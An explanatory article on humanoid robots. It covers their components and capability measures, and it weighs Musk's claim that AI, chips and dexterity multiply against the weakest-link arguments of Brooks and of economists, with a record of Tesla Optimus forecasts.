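# What drives progress in humanoid robots, and whether the drivers multiply

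## What a humanoid robot consists of and how its ability is measured

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with two legs, a torso, two arms and usually hands. Its builders want it to work in places designed for people, with things like stairs, door handles and cups. Better AI models, faster chips, and better motors and hands are drivers of progress, meaning technical trends that could make these robots more capable. In February 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid named Optimus, said that the drivers grow exponentially and multiply one another, and that robots building robots will add a further feedback loop. Others hold that the slowest-improving part limits overall progress, or that AI models and training data decide almost everything. Judging between these views requires knowing what the robot consists of and what "more capable" means.

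Some humanoids simplify the full body plan. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), a paper on designing bodies and controllers together, lists the usual simplifications: no hands, a child-sized frame, wheels in place of legs, and fewer or poorer sensors. Engineers describe a robot's body by its degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its joints can move. The G1, a common research robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, has 29 in its body. *HumDex* (2026) adds two hands with 20 each, for a total of 40 in the hands, more than in the rest of the robot.

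### From camera to fingertip

When a humanoid picks up a cup, cameras in its head, and often on its wrists, supply the images. *Physical AI* (2026), a long survey of the field by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains that glass, metal and plain surfaces can leave gaps in a depth reading. The hand also tends to block the head camera's view of the cup just as the fingers reach it.

Other sensors measure the state of the robot's own body. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, but an encoder on the motor side of a gearbox doesn't detect play or bending in the gears, so the hand can be slightly out of position even when every reading looks right. Touch sensors can detect that the cup is slipping, which joint angles don't show. One common type uses a tiny camera behind a soft fingertip to record how the skin deforms, though the skin wears and the readings drift. Many robots have no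 touch sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of humanoid test tasks says that the company Physical Intelligence gets robots to insert keys without force sensing, using only cameras and more demonstrations.

All these readings go to the policy, the program (usually a trained neural network) that turns what the robot senses into movements. A policy can identify an object correctly and still handle it badly. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated test in which a general AI model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once the testers added a hint about where to hold it, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

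The policy runs on a chip, which must compute each action before the robot needs it. One G1 controller covered in *Physical AI* computes new joint targets 50 times a second, and each computation takes under a millisecond on the robot's own processor. Policies that work from images need more computation. Another G1 system, HOMIE, runs its walking controller on board but runs its image-based arm policy on a separate computer, connected by cable, at 10 updates a second. If that connection fails while the robot is holding the cup, the legs may keep balancing, but the arm needs a fallback behavior chosen in advance.

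Electronics at each joint then compare the target angle with the measured one and adjust the motor current. When the robot touches something, the contact force is roughly the stiffness of this correction times the position error. At an effective stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of one millimetre produces about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10-kilogram mass. A lower stiffness produces less force for the same error but holds a load less firmly.

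An actuator consists of the motor, gears and electronics that move one joint. A gear reduction of *N* to 1 multiplies the motor's torque by about *N* (less friction losses) and divides its speed by *N*, but it multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by *N*². A heavily geared arm is therefore strong but yields poorly when it bumps into something. Heat also limits the actuator. It grows with the square of the current, so an arm may be able to lift a load for a moment but not keep holding it. Researchers who recorded very dynamic motions on G1 robots overheated the motors and partly damaged two of the robots.

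The last component is the hand. Finger motors are small, often heavily geared, and work close to their force limits, so a gap between commanded and delivered force matters more in a finger than in a leg. Hands also wear out. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a market study by the consultancy Roland Berger, estimates that an advanced hand in volume use lasts less than a year.

The whole path is a loop, so the robot can recover from small errors. The American robot maker Figure reports in *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* that its policy picks up a glass with one hand, turns it, places it with the other, and recovers from missed grasps.

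### Two kinds of AI control, and two speeds

Most recent work on manipulation uses robot foundation models, which are large policies that developers train on data from many tasks, and often many robots, then adapt to particular tasks or robots. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from such a model and still fine-tunes it on data from the task. A common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm and hand motions.

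A coding agent, by contrast, is a general language model, of the sort behind chatbots, that controls the robot by writing and running code or issuing commands, inspecting the result and trying again. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, presents a benchmark in which each model gets five practice attempts at a task with a simulated G1. The model keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. A coding agent needs no robot-specific training, although a developer may add some. Its performance depends partly on the ready-made functions its designers supply, because a command such as "grasp the object at this point" is far easier to use well than a list of joint angles.

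Language models and vision-language-action models (VLAs) can work together. Anthropic compared language models that steered a robot arm directly with models that supervised a pretrained VLA. The models that steered the arm directly finished the full task at most 5.5 percent of the time. Those that supervised the VLA did far better, though their supervision still somewhat reduced the VLA's performance.

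Many humanoids divide the work in a similar way. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes one model that draws up a plan and a second that turns the plan into low-level commands. The work is split because a large model may need seconds to work out the next step, and a robot that is tipping over must react sooner. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers: a slow planner that interprets the scene and the request, a network that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a controller for balance and contact that runs 1,000 times a second. Upgrading the planner does not change the two faster layers.

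### Where the training data come from

Language models learned from text that people had already written. No comparable store of robot movements exists, so developers have to make one.

The direct way to collect demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. In HOMIE, the operator wears an arm exoskeleton and sensing gloves and uses foot pedals to make the robot walk, turn and squat. The system records images, joint positions and commands, and the policy learns to reproduce the operator's commands. *Physical AI* reports that after 50 demonstrations per task, the robot squatted and picked a tomato off a low sofa in 11 of 15 trials. The operator feels no forces through the equipment, so the demonstrations contain little information about how hard to grip.

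Teleoperation can also test whether a robot's body is good enough for a job. If a person can do the job through the robot, the body is good enough, and any failure when the robot works on its own comes from the policy, its sensing or its computing. An operator's failure is weaker evidence that the body is inadequate, because a clumsy interface could also be the cause.

In simulation, a policy practises on virtual copies of the robot, which can fall any number of times without breaking. Transferring the policy to a real robot is difficult because real joints have friction, delay and limits that vary with temperature, and a policy trained without them may command movements the motors cannot deliver. Some teams measure how real actuators respond and build that response into the simulator. Roland Berger says simulation speeds up development by reducing the early need for data, but cannot replace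 trials on hardware.

### The measures of ability

Capability here means the range of physical tasks a robot completes, and how reliably, how fast and at what cost. The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. Artificial Analysis, for example, counts a pour-over coffee task as done when at least 150 millilitres pass through the dripper and no more than 5 percent spills. Many benchmarks also give partial credit, so their scores are not success rates. The leading model scored 71.0 out of 100 but fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Small samples are a common weakness. The tomato result, 11 successes in 15 trials, is compatible with a true rate between about 48 and 89 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. Test conditions also matter. Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer, meaning success with objects and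 places the robot has not met before, and they advise against assuming it.

A robot that is reliable at each step can still often fail at a long task. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Figure showed a robot performing 61 consecutive actions at a dishwasher, according to The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. At 99 percent reliability per action, a robot would complete all 61 only 54 percent of the time, and reaching 90 percent would take about 99.8 percent per action. In practice, steps are not independent. A cup that sits crooked in the hand makes every later step harder, while a robot that notices a mistake and retries can do much better than the formula predicts.

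Time per task is usually expressed as a ratio to a human worker's time. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower, though a robot that works 20 hours a day makes up part of the difference.

The cost per completed task should include failed attempts. If every attempt costs the same, it is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-evaluation company Playground, reports that a coding agent completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, at about $115 in model use per completed task. If it completed nine in ten and nothing else changed, the cost would fall to about $12.

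Head-to-head ratings compare policies with each other. On Playground's scale, a lead of *d* points means odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1 of outscoring the rival on the same benchmark. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead about 1.8 to 1. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a related approach, modelled on the crowdsourced comparison of chatbots, that spreads evaluation on real robots over many sites. Ratings are good for tracking progress when tasks and laboratories differ, but they are relative, so a high rating doesn't mean that a policy usually succeeds. The agent that finishes a tenth of those hardest tasks still has odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring the best policy of October 2024.

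The choice of measure affects whether the drivers of progress appear to multiply. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so steady growth in the odds of success looks like slowing progress as the rate nears that limit. For example, a tenfold gain in the odds takes a robot from a 50 percent success rate to 91 percent, and a second tenfold gain takes it only to 99 percent.

### Why a backflip says little about a cup

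The best-known robot videos show running, dancing and flips, which are real achievements of motors and control but pose a different problem from handling objects. A controller for such movements usually trains in simulation to follow a recording of a human body, with a reward at every instant for staying close to it. In one system that *Physical AI* describes, an attempt counts as successful if every tracked body part stays within half a metre of the recording, whereas a stiff arm that is one millimetre off can push a cup over. The robot's body also stays the same from one flip to the next, while the objects it handles change in weight and shape from task to task, and it can move them only through the contacts of its fingers.

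In the Artificial Analysis test, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. Robots already deliver food and carry goods around warehouses, while most handling and assembly tasks remain in the lab. Many of the robots making these deliveries are not humanoids, so the comparison is more between tasks than between robot bodies.

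A humanoid's hands can affect how well its legs keep it balanced. In tennis-serve experiments, a G1 with its heavier multi-fingered hand could not keep its balance through a professional-style swing, so the researchers used a light gripper for that swing.

### Capability, cost and number

What one humanoid can do, what it costs and how many exist can change independently, though news reports often conflate them. The Chinese maker UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, but one of its executives acknowledged, according to Techstrong, that they produce only 30 to 50 percent as much as human workers on selected tasks. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts of a typical humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000. A cheaper motor of the same strength would lower that cost without enabling the robot to do any new tasks, while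 a software update can add tasks and leave the cost of parts unchanged. Cost per task is distinct from the machine's price and belongs under capability, because it depends on how quickly the robot works and how often it fails.

Whether AI, chips and dexterity multiply is mainly a question about what one robot can do. The price and number of robots matter here when they affect that ability, for instance when a larger fleet supplies more training data.

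## The case that AI, chips and dexterity multiply

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison, Musk said humanoid robots will improve through exponential growth in digital intelligence, AI chip capability and "electromechanical dexterity", or how well the motors, joints and hands work. He described a robot's usefulness as "roughly those three things multiplied by each other". He expects growth to speed up further once robots build robots.

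Musk had used nearly the same words on Moonshots, the podcast of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, in a conversation that took place on 22 December 2025 and came out in January. The transcript is on the Singju Post, a site that publishes transcripts. Diamandis asked when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best human surgeons, and Musk answered three years. He added that by then there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. Later in the conversation he allowed a fourth year as a margin. He explained the predicted speed by citing "three exponentials multiplied by each other". Diamandis agreed and added that surgeons get better with each operation, and robots could pool their experience.

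### Why the drivers might multiply

Musk didn't argue in either interview for multiplying the three drivers rather than adding them, but there is a good argument for it. A five-fingered hand adds more to a robot whose policy can tie a knot than to one whose policy can only open and close the grip, whereas in a sum it would add the same amount to both. The cooking-pot test showed this effect when a better choice of where to grip made the same hands more useful. A good policy is also worth more with a good hand, because the robot can carry out more of the actions the policy selects.

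AI and dexterity multiply when progress is measured by the number of tasks a robot can do. Suppose a policy has learned 20 kinds of movement, such as twisting, folding and inserting, and the hand can hold 30 kinds of object. That makes up to 600 pairs of movement and object. Doubling either number raises the maximum to 1,200, and doubling both raises it to 2,400. Many pairs, such as folding a hammer, are not real tasks, but if the share of sensible pairs stays about the same, the number of tasks still grows in proportion to the product of the two numbers.

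A robot's daily output is also a product: attempts per hour, times success rate, times hours of operation. A robot that makes 30 attempts an hour, succeeds at 80 percent of them and runs for 10 hours completes 240 tasks a day. A faster chip might raise the attempt rate, a better policy the success rate and more durable motors the hours of operation. A 20 percent gain in any of the three raises output by 20 percent, whatever the other two are. This is probably the strongest support for Musk's claim, since "usefulness" is closer to work done in a day than to a test score.

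The argument would also explain why a company might pay for both an expensive hand and expensive AI in the same robot. If the drivers multiply, a robot with half the intelligence and half the dexterity is worth only a quarter as much. When Patel asked about Chinese humanoids that sell for $6,000 or $13,000, Musk replied that Optimus would cost more because Tesla is designing it to have a lot of intelligence and at least human dexterity.

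### The formula and a worked example

Write *A* for AI, *C* for chips, *D* for dexterity and *U* for usefulness. Musk's claim is then

*U* = *A* × *C* × *D*

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln *U* = ln *A* + ln *C* + ln *D*

Growth rates therefore add when measured in logarithms, but not as ordinary percentages. In an invented example, AI improves by 100 percent a year, chips by 40 percent and dexterity by 10 percent. The percentages sum to 150, but usefulness grows by 208 percent, because 2 × 1.4 × 1.1 = 3.08. The logarithms sum to about 1.125 (0.693 + 0.336 + 0.095), and *e* to that power is again 3.08. After five years AI is 32 times as good, chips 5.4 times and dexterity 1.6 times, so the robot is about 277 times as useful.

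Multiplying exponentials produces an ordinary exponential with a higher growth rate. Musk called this a "triple exponential" when talking to Diamandis, which makes the growth sound steeper than it is. In the example, usefulness doubles every 7.4 months in both the first year and the fifth. The doubling time would shrink only if at least one driver began to grow at a faster rate, for instance because robots had begun to build robots.

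The formula also implies that the slowest driver matters little. If dexterity stopped improving, the robot in the example would still become 172 times as useful in five years. This is hard to reconcile with something else Musk told Patel, that in electromechanical terms the hand is harder than everything else in the robot combined. If today's hands were good enough for a 172-fold gain, there would be much less reason to struggle to build better ones.

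### What the factors measure

Chips help a robot mainly by running its AI model. A faster chip can run a larger model, or the same model more often, and chips in data centres help train better models. If *A* measures how well the robot's AI performs, it already includes these gains, and multiplying by *C* counts them twice. Musk, for example, told Diamandis that AI improves about tenfold a year, a figure that combines better algorithms with better computers. An *A* that grows at this rate already includes *C*. In the invented example, if the 100 percent for AI includes the contribution of chips, the yearly factor is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, and the gain over five years is about 52 times, less than a fifth of 277.

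A defender can fix this by defining *A* as how well a model performs for a given amount of computation, and *C* as the computation available to the robot in the time it has. The two are then separate, so multiplying them is at least reasonable. How fast *C* grows is still uncertain. Musk said that moving from what the industry calls 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre manufacturing improves a chip by only about 10 percent, though he expects much more from better chip design.

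A deeper problem is the lack of units. Engineers can count a chip's operations per second, but they have no agreed scale for digital intelligence or dexterity, and the growth rate depends on the scale they choose. An improvement of 100 percent a year on one scale is 41 percent a year on a scale that is its square root. Dexterity may not even be one quantity. In the tennis-serve experiments, a multi-fingered hand gave the G1 better fingers, but the hand's extra weight made the robot lose its balance.

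One way to allow for different scales is to give each factor an exponent:

*U* = *A*^α × *C*^β × *D*^γ

The drivers still multiply here, because doubling one always raises usefulness by the same factor, but that factor now depends on the driver's exponent. With all three exponents at one half, the five-year gain in the example drops from 277 times to about 17 times. Musk's word "roughly" is consistent with either result. Someone would have to define *A* and *D* and then measure the exponents.

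Success rates also cannot exceed 100 percent. Even if the 277-fold gain applies to the odds of success, it takes a robot from 50 percent to 99.6 percent, which only doubles the number of completed tasks. The gain may be worth more in practice, because a robot that fails once in 278 tries may not need a person watching it. Still, the formula fits better with measures that aren't close to a limit, such as the number of different tasks a robot can do.

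### The "three hard things" and the missing data

Later in the interview with Patel, Musk gave a different list, with manufacturing in place of chips. He said there are "really only three hard things" for humanoid robots: real-world intelligence, the hand, and manufacturing at scale.

Both lists can be right, because the formula is about what makes a robot useful and the second list is about what Tesla finds difficult. Tesla already develops AI chips for its cars and plans to put the same ones in the robot. It had to design the body's motors, gears, power electronics and sensors itself because no supply chain existed. Manufacturing at scale affects what one robot can do mainly because a larger fleet collects more training data.

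Neither list includes data, but Patel raised the subject. He pointed out that Tesla's cars recorded millions of hours of people driving, whereas Tesla can't sell robots that don't work to collect data from them, and a humanoid has dozens more joints to control. Musk conceded that this was "an important limitation and difference from cars", and said Tesla would soon have 10 million cars on the road, which would be hard to match. As a substitute, he proposes an "Optimus Academy", in which at least 10,000 robots, and maybe 20,000 to 30,000, practise tasks by trial and error while millions of simulated robots do the same.

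If Tesla has to get its data this way, progress in AI depends partly on how many robots it can build and how long they last. If a hand broke after a few weeks of practice, Tesla would lose training data as well as having to pay for a repair. This link could help or hurt Musk's case. A better hand would improve *D* directly and *A* through the extra practice, so the total gain would be larger than the formula implies, but a fragile hand would hold back both *D* and *A*.

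### The forecasts and what happened

When Musk announced Optimus in August 2021, he said Tesla would probably have a prototype the next year, and one walked on stage in September 2022. His production forecasts have been less accurate. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", in high production for other companies in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported from Tesla's January 2025 earnings call that the company aimed to make several thousand robots that year, followed by exponential growth.

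A year later, Fortune (2026) noted in its article on the surgery forecast that Optimus had missed its production targets. The same month, Musk warned that the start would be slow, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*. He explained to Patel that the output of a new product follows an S-curve, which starts very slowly, grows exponentially and then levels off, and that Optimus's curve would be stretched out because almost every part is new.

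The exponential stretch may have begun. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), citing The Information, reports that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. But Tesla used most of the new robots for testing, training and data collection, and those at work in its factories did specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas. Output grew about tenfold in a few months, with no sign that each robot's usefulness grew nearly as fast.

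In October Musk moved the first deliveries to outside customers to around the end of 2027. He said on the earnings call that Tesla first had to solve the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including keeping a robot from wearing out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said some custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk agreed that the hand was difficult, because fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does. Tesla still had no fleet of robots collecting data, and the planned size of the Academy was now 10,000 to 20,000.

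The date did not change at the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that a useful Optimus, made at scale, should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) adds that the first customers would use the robots for industrial work that is dangerous, repetitive or continuous. Musk also told shareholders that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue, so he has a strong commercial interest in optimism. High production for other companies, which he had hoped for in 2026, is now at least a year late. The surgery forecast is due in December 2028, or December 2029 with his margin. The current schedule therefore leaves one or two years between the first factory jobs for customers and operations that no human surgeon can match.

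The formula includes no growth rates or starting point, so it is compatible with any delivery date. Delays in delivering robots therefore don't refute it, but they count against the very fast rates that Musk reads into it.

Musk's reasons for the delay don't fit the formula well. If AI, the hand and durability multiply, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, so Tesla could pair excellent AI with a mediocre hand and sell a somewhat less useful robot now. Musk is instead waiting until all three are good enough. All three may still be so low that the robot is worth little to a buyer, but under the formula more AI alone should be enough to fix that, and Musk didn't say that it would be.

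On other subjects, Musk often reasons from the scarcest input. He told Diamandis that AI chips are useless without electricity to turn them on, and that one should always ask what the limiting factor is. He said much the same about making Optimus. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that he said on the October call that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that output will depend on the weakest link in their supply.

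## The case that the weakest part sets the pace

Rodney Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, first at MIT and later at Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies. He accepts that several of the drivers are improving. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, called this a golden age for deploying robots, with plenty of onboard computing power, cameras borrowed from smartphones and strong motors from electric scooters. But he thinks these gains won't produce a useful general-purpose humanoid while its dexterity and safety lag so far behind. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and has pitched to investors who preferred humanoids, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as Musk does.

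### Touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge datasets, but in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech understandable. People have long recorded sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. In September 2025 Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots largely on video of people working, which Brooks argues leaves out most of the information a robot needs to use its hands.

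He cites as evidence an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

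The experiment shows how much people rely on touch, but it is weaker evidence about robots. The woman had lost a sense she had used all her life, and she still lit the match. A reader objected that a system trained without touch from the start could learn to use other signals. Brooks replied that he was ruling out only ordinary cameras on their own. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires.

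His second complaint is that the policy a robot learns usually maps what the sensors detect now to what the robot should do now. People seem to follow a plan with their hands and adjust it by touch, so Brooks thinks a dexterous robot must learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Physical Intelligence's robots later managed to insert a key without force sensing, which counts against the strongest version of the touch argument. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, who guessed from videos that robots trained by demonstration were precise to about one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, but inserting a key takes far more precision. Cameras are therefore enough for at least some delicate jobs, though they are unlikely to be enough for reaching into a bag and picking out the right object by feel, another of Brooks's examples.

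### Falling over

Brooks also argues that full-size walking humanoids are dangerous to people nearby. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass rises eightfold, and he estimates that its motors must put in at least eight times as much energy to keep it balanced. If the robot falls anyway, that energy can swing a metal leg into someone nearby. The fall itself releases 16 times as much energy, because eight times the mass falls from twice the height. Small humanoids that seem harmless are therefore poor evidence that full-size ones are safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size robot when it is walking.

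The emergency stop button that is standard on industrial robots doesn't solve the problem, because cutting the power can make a balancing robot fall. A reader who appeared to work for the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics replied that factories can keep robots and people apart, and described a 24-month plan for a robot safe enough to leave its enclosure. Many makers are also introducing lighter robots, but Brooks (2026) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that these can't carry much or hold up an elderly person who needs help to stand. Better AI could reduce falls, but it wouldn't reduce a robot's weight.

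In the same article, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allowed that it may improve markedly before then. In July 2026, he added in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had seen no solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed. Others in the industry expect much faster progress. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American.

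### Hands, reliability and parts

Some humanoid builders share part of this view. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that his company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid that also does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the start-up Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that failed because the technology wasn't ready.

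Neither of them blamed a particular part, but others have. Tesla's engineers single out the hand, and Musk expects the supply of the scarcest part to limit Optimus production. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work. Robot arms can already last for years, but Roland Berger estimates that an advanced hand lasts less than one. One of Rethink's Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, equivalent to four years of nonstop use.

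Brooks also doubts that mechanical parts can improve the way chips have. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks says that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be to lift what a person lifts, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. A chip that improves by 40 percent a year achieves a fourfold gain in about four years and then keeps improving. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks identifies two errors behind the forecasts for humanoids: "exponentialism", the habit of expecting exponential growth everywhere, and underestimating how long deployment takes.

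### When multiplication creates a bottleneck

Economists have a model for products that one bad part can ruin. In 1986 a faulty seal called an O-ring led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that the O-ring model takes its name from that accident. Michael Kremer published the model in 1993. In simplified form, a product requires *n* tasks, each done with a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and its value is

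*Y* = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is the value if every task goes perfectly. If one *q* is close to zero, the product is nearly worthless however well the other tasks go.

This is multiplication, as in Musk's formula, except that no factor can exceed 1. Suppose a robot's AI chooses the right action 90 percent of the time and its hand carries the action out 30 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the robot succeeds 27 percent of the time. A perfect AI would raise that only to 30 percent, while a perfect hand would raise it to 90 percent. A 10 percent relative improvement in either one still has the same effect, but the AI has little room left to improve and the hand has a lot. Someone who watched only the AI get better would correctly conclude that the hand was a bottleneck, even though the two multiply.

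The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps, such as loading the dishwasher. If a robot gets each of 20 independent steps right 95 percent of the time, it finishes the task only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 82 percent of the time. If 19 steps work 99.9 percent of the time but the last works only half the time, the robot finishes 49 percent of its attempts. Perfecting the 19 good steps would add one percentage point, while raising the bad one to 99 percent would nearly double the success rate.

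Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes a similar limit on speed. If a share *p* of a job's time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a robot spends 40 seconds of a task computing and 60 seconds moving, a chip ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 seconds to 64, so the robot works about 1.6 times as fast. No chip can bring the total below 60 seconds, because a faster chip doesn't shorten the movement.

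### One formula for the whole range

A standard formula in economics covers everything between easy substitution and a strict bottleneck. With *A*, *C* and *D* again standing for AI, chips and dexterity, it is

*U* = (*a* × *A*^r + *c* × *C*^r + *d* × *D*^r)^(1/r), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights *a*, *c* and *d* add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily strength in one driver makes up for weakness in another. As σ approaches zero, only the weakest driver counts. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes a geometric average. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with each weight equal to a share of the working time.

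With the growth rates from the invented example (100, 40 and 10 percent a year), equal weights and all three drivers starting at 1, the outcomes after five years are:

| How the drivers combine | Gain in usefulness | Gain if dexterity never improves |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 277 times | 172 times |
| Geometric average (σ = 1) | 6.5 times | 5.6 times |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 3.6 times | 2.5 times |
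| Strict weakest link (σ = 0) | 1.6 times | no gain |

The biggest drop in the table, from 277 to 6.5, comes from replacing the product of the drivers with their geometric average, not from bottlenecks. Doubling all three drivers makes the product eight times as large but only doubles an average. The geometric average still multiplies the drivers, but it then takes the cube root of the result. The bottleneck accounts for the rest of the drop, from 6.5 to 3.6 or 1.6.

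At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely good AI would raise the five-year gain only from 3.6-fold to 3.7-fold. If dexterity improved by 40 percent a year instead of 10, the gain would be 7.4-fold.

These figures assume that the three drivers start level, and the result can be very different if they don't. If AI starts at 0.05 and the other two at 1, usefulness under the strict weakest-link rule doubles every year for five years, a 32-fold gain, because AI is both the weakest driver and the fastest-growing. In the sixth year AI overtakes dexterity, and growth falls to about 10 percent a year. Several years of rapid progress therefore would not rule out a later bottleneck.

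### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same kind of formula to whole economies, with tasks in place of drivers and an elasticity below 1. Every task is then essential, and output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited. They cite estimates of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, so the 0.5 in the example is a reasonable number to try. But it comes from research on industries and may not hold for the parts of a robot.

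When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, simulated income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary, and the historical data come partly from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in a given year. Jones (2026) concludes more generally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains must wait until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

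His most striking example is the computer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his remark that a desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computing power therefore grew 40 to 45 percent a year for half a century, about the rate assumed for chips in the example. This is good evidence that one driver can grow exponentially for decades without making everything else grow as fast. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a faster conventional computer still needed a person to decide what to do with it.

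Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint and many AI researchers don't. The dispute about humanoids is similar.

### Ways around a weak part

If one part holds the robot back, improving that part helps most, so money and engineers should move to it, as when Tesla designed its own actuators. Some growth models also allow rapid progress despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes one in which runaway growth is possible, provided automation advances fast enough.

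Money helps only if it goes to the right place, and Brooks thinks most of it doesn't. He points out that researchers have worked on robot manipulation for more than 65 years, yet the two-fingered gripper of the mid-1960s is still the most common robot hand. He suspects the companies and investors would reach their goal sooner if they spent a fifth as much and gave it all to university researchers. He may be wrong about universities, but the history of robot hands suggests that a known bottleneck can remain after decades of work. Today's budgets are far larger, though, so past progress may understate what is possible.

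Software can also compensate for a poor hand. The robot that gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time finishes 36 percent of its tasks. If it can detect each failure and try once more with the same odds, each step works 99.75 percent of the time, and the robot finishes 95 percent of its tasks with the same hand. This may be the best answer to the reliability argument, because better AI can help robots detect mistakes and try again. But a second try doesn't help if the first one broke the glass, or if the hand is too weak for the job.

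A third way round is to choose or change the task. Suction grippers have become much better at picking goods from jumbled piles, and companies that ship goods choose plastic bags that suction won't tear. Brooks himself expects many useful robots to have special-purpose hands like these, and he thinks controlling them may be simple enough to learn from cameras. Past automation also depended heavily on which tasks machines took on. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth since 1950 if machines had improved as they did but never taken on new tasks.

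Humanoid makers, though, promise a machine that fits into existing jobs without anyone redesigning the work, and changing the task gives up part of that promise. If a warehouse has to change its packaging and layout anyway, a wheeled robot with suction cups may be the better purchase.

### Self-driving cars as a test

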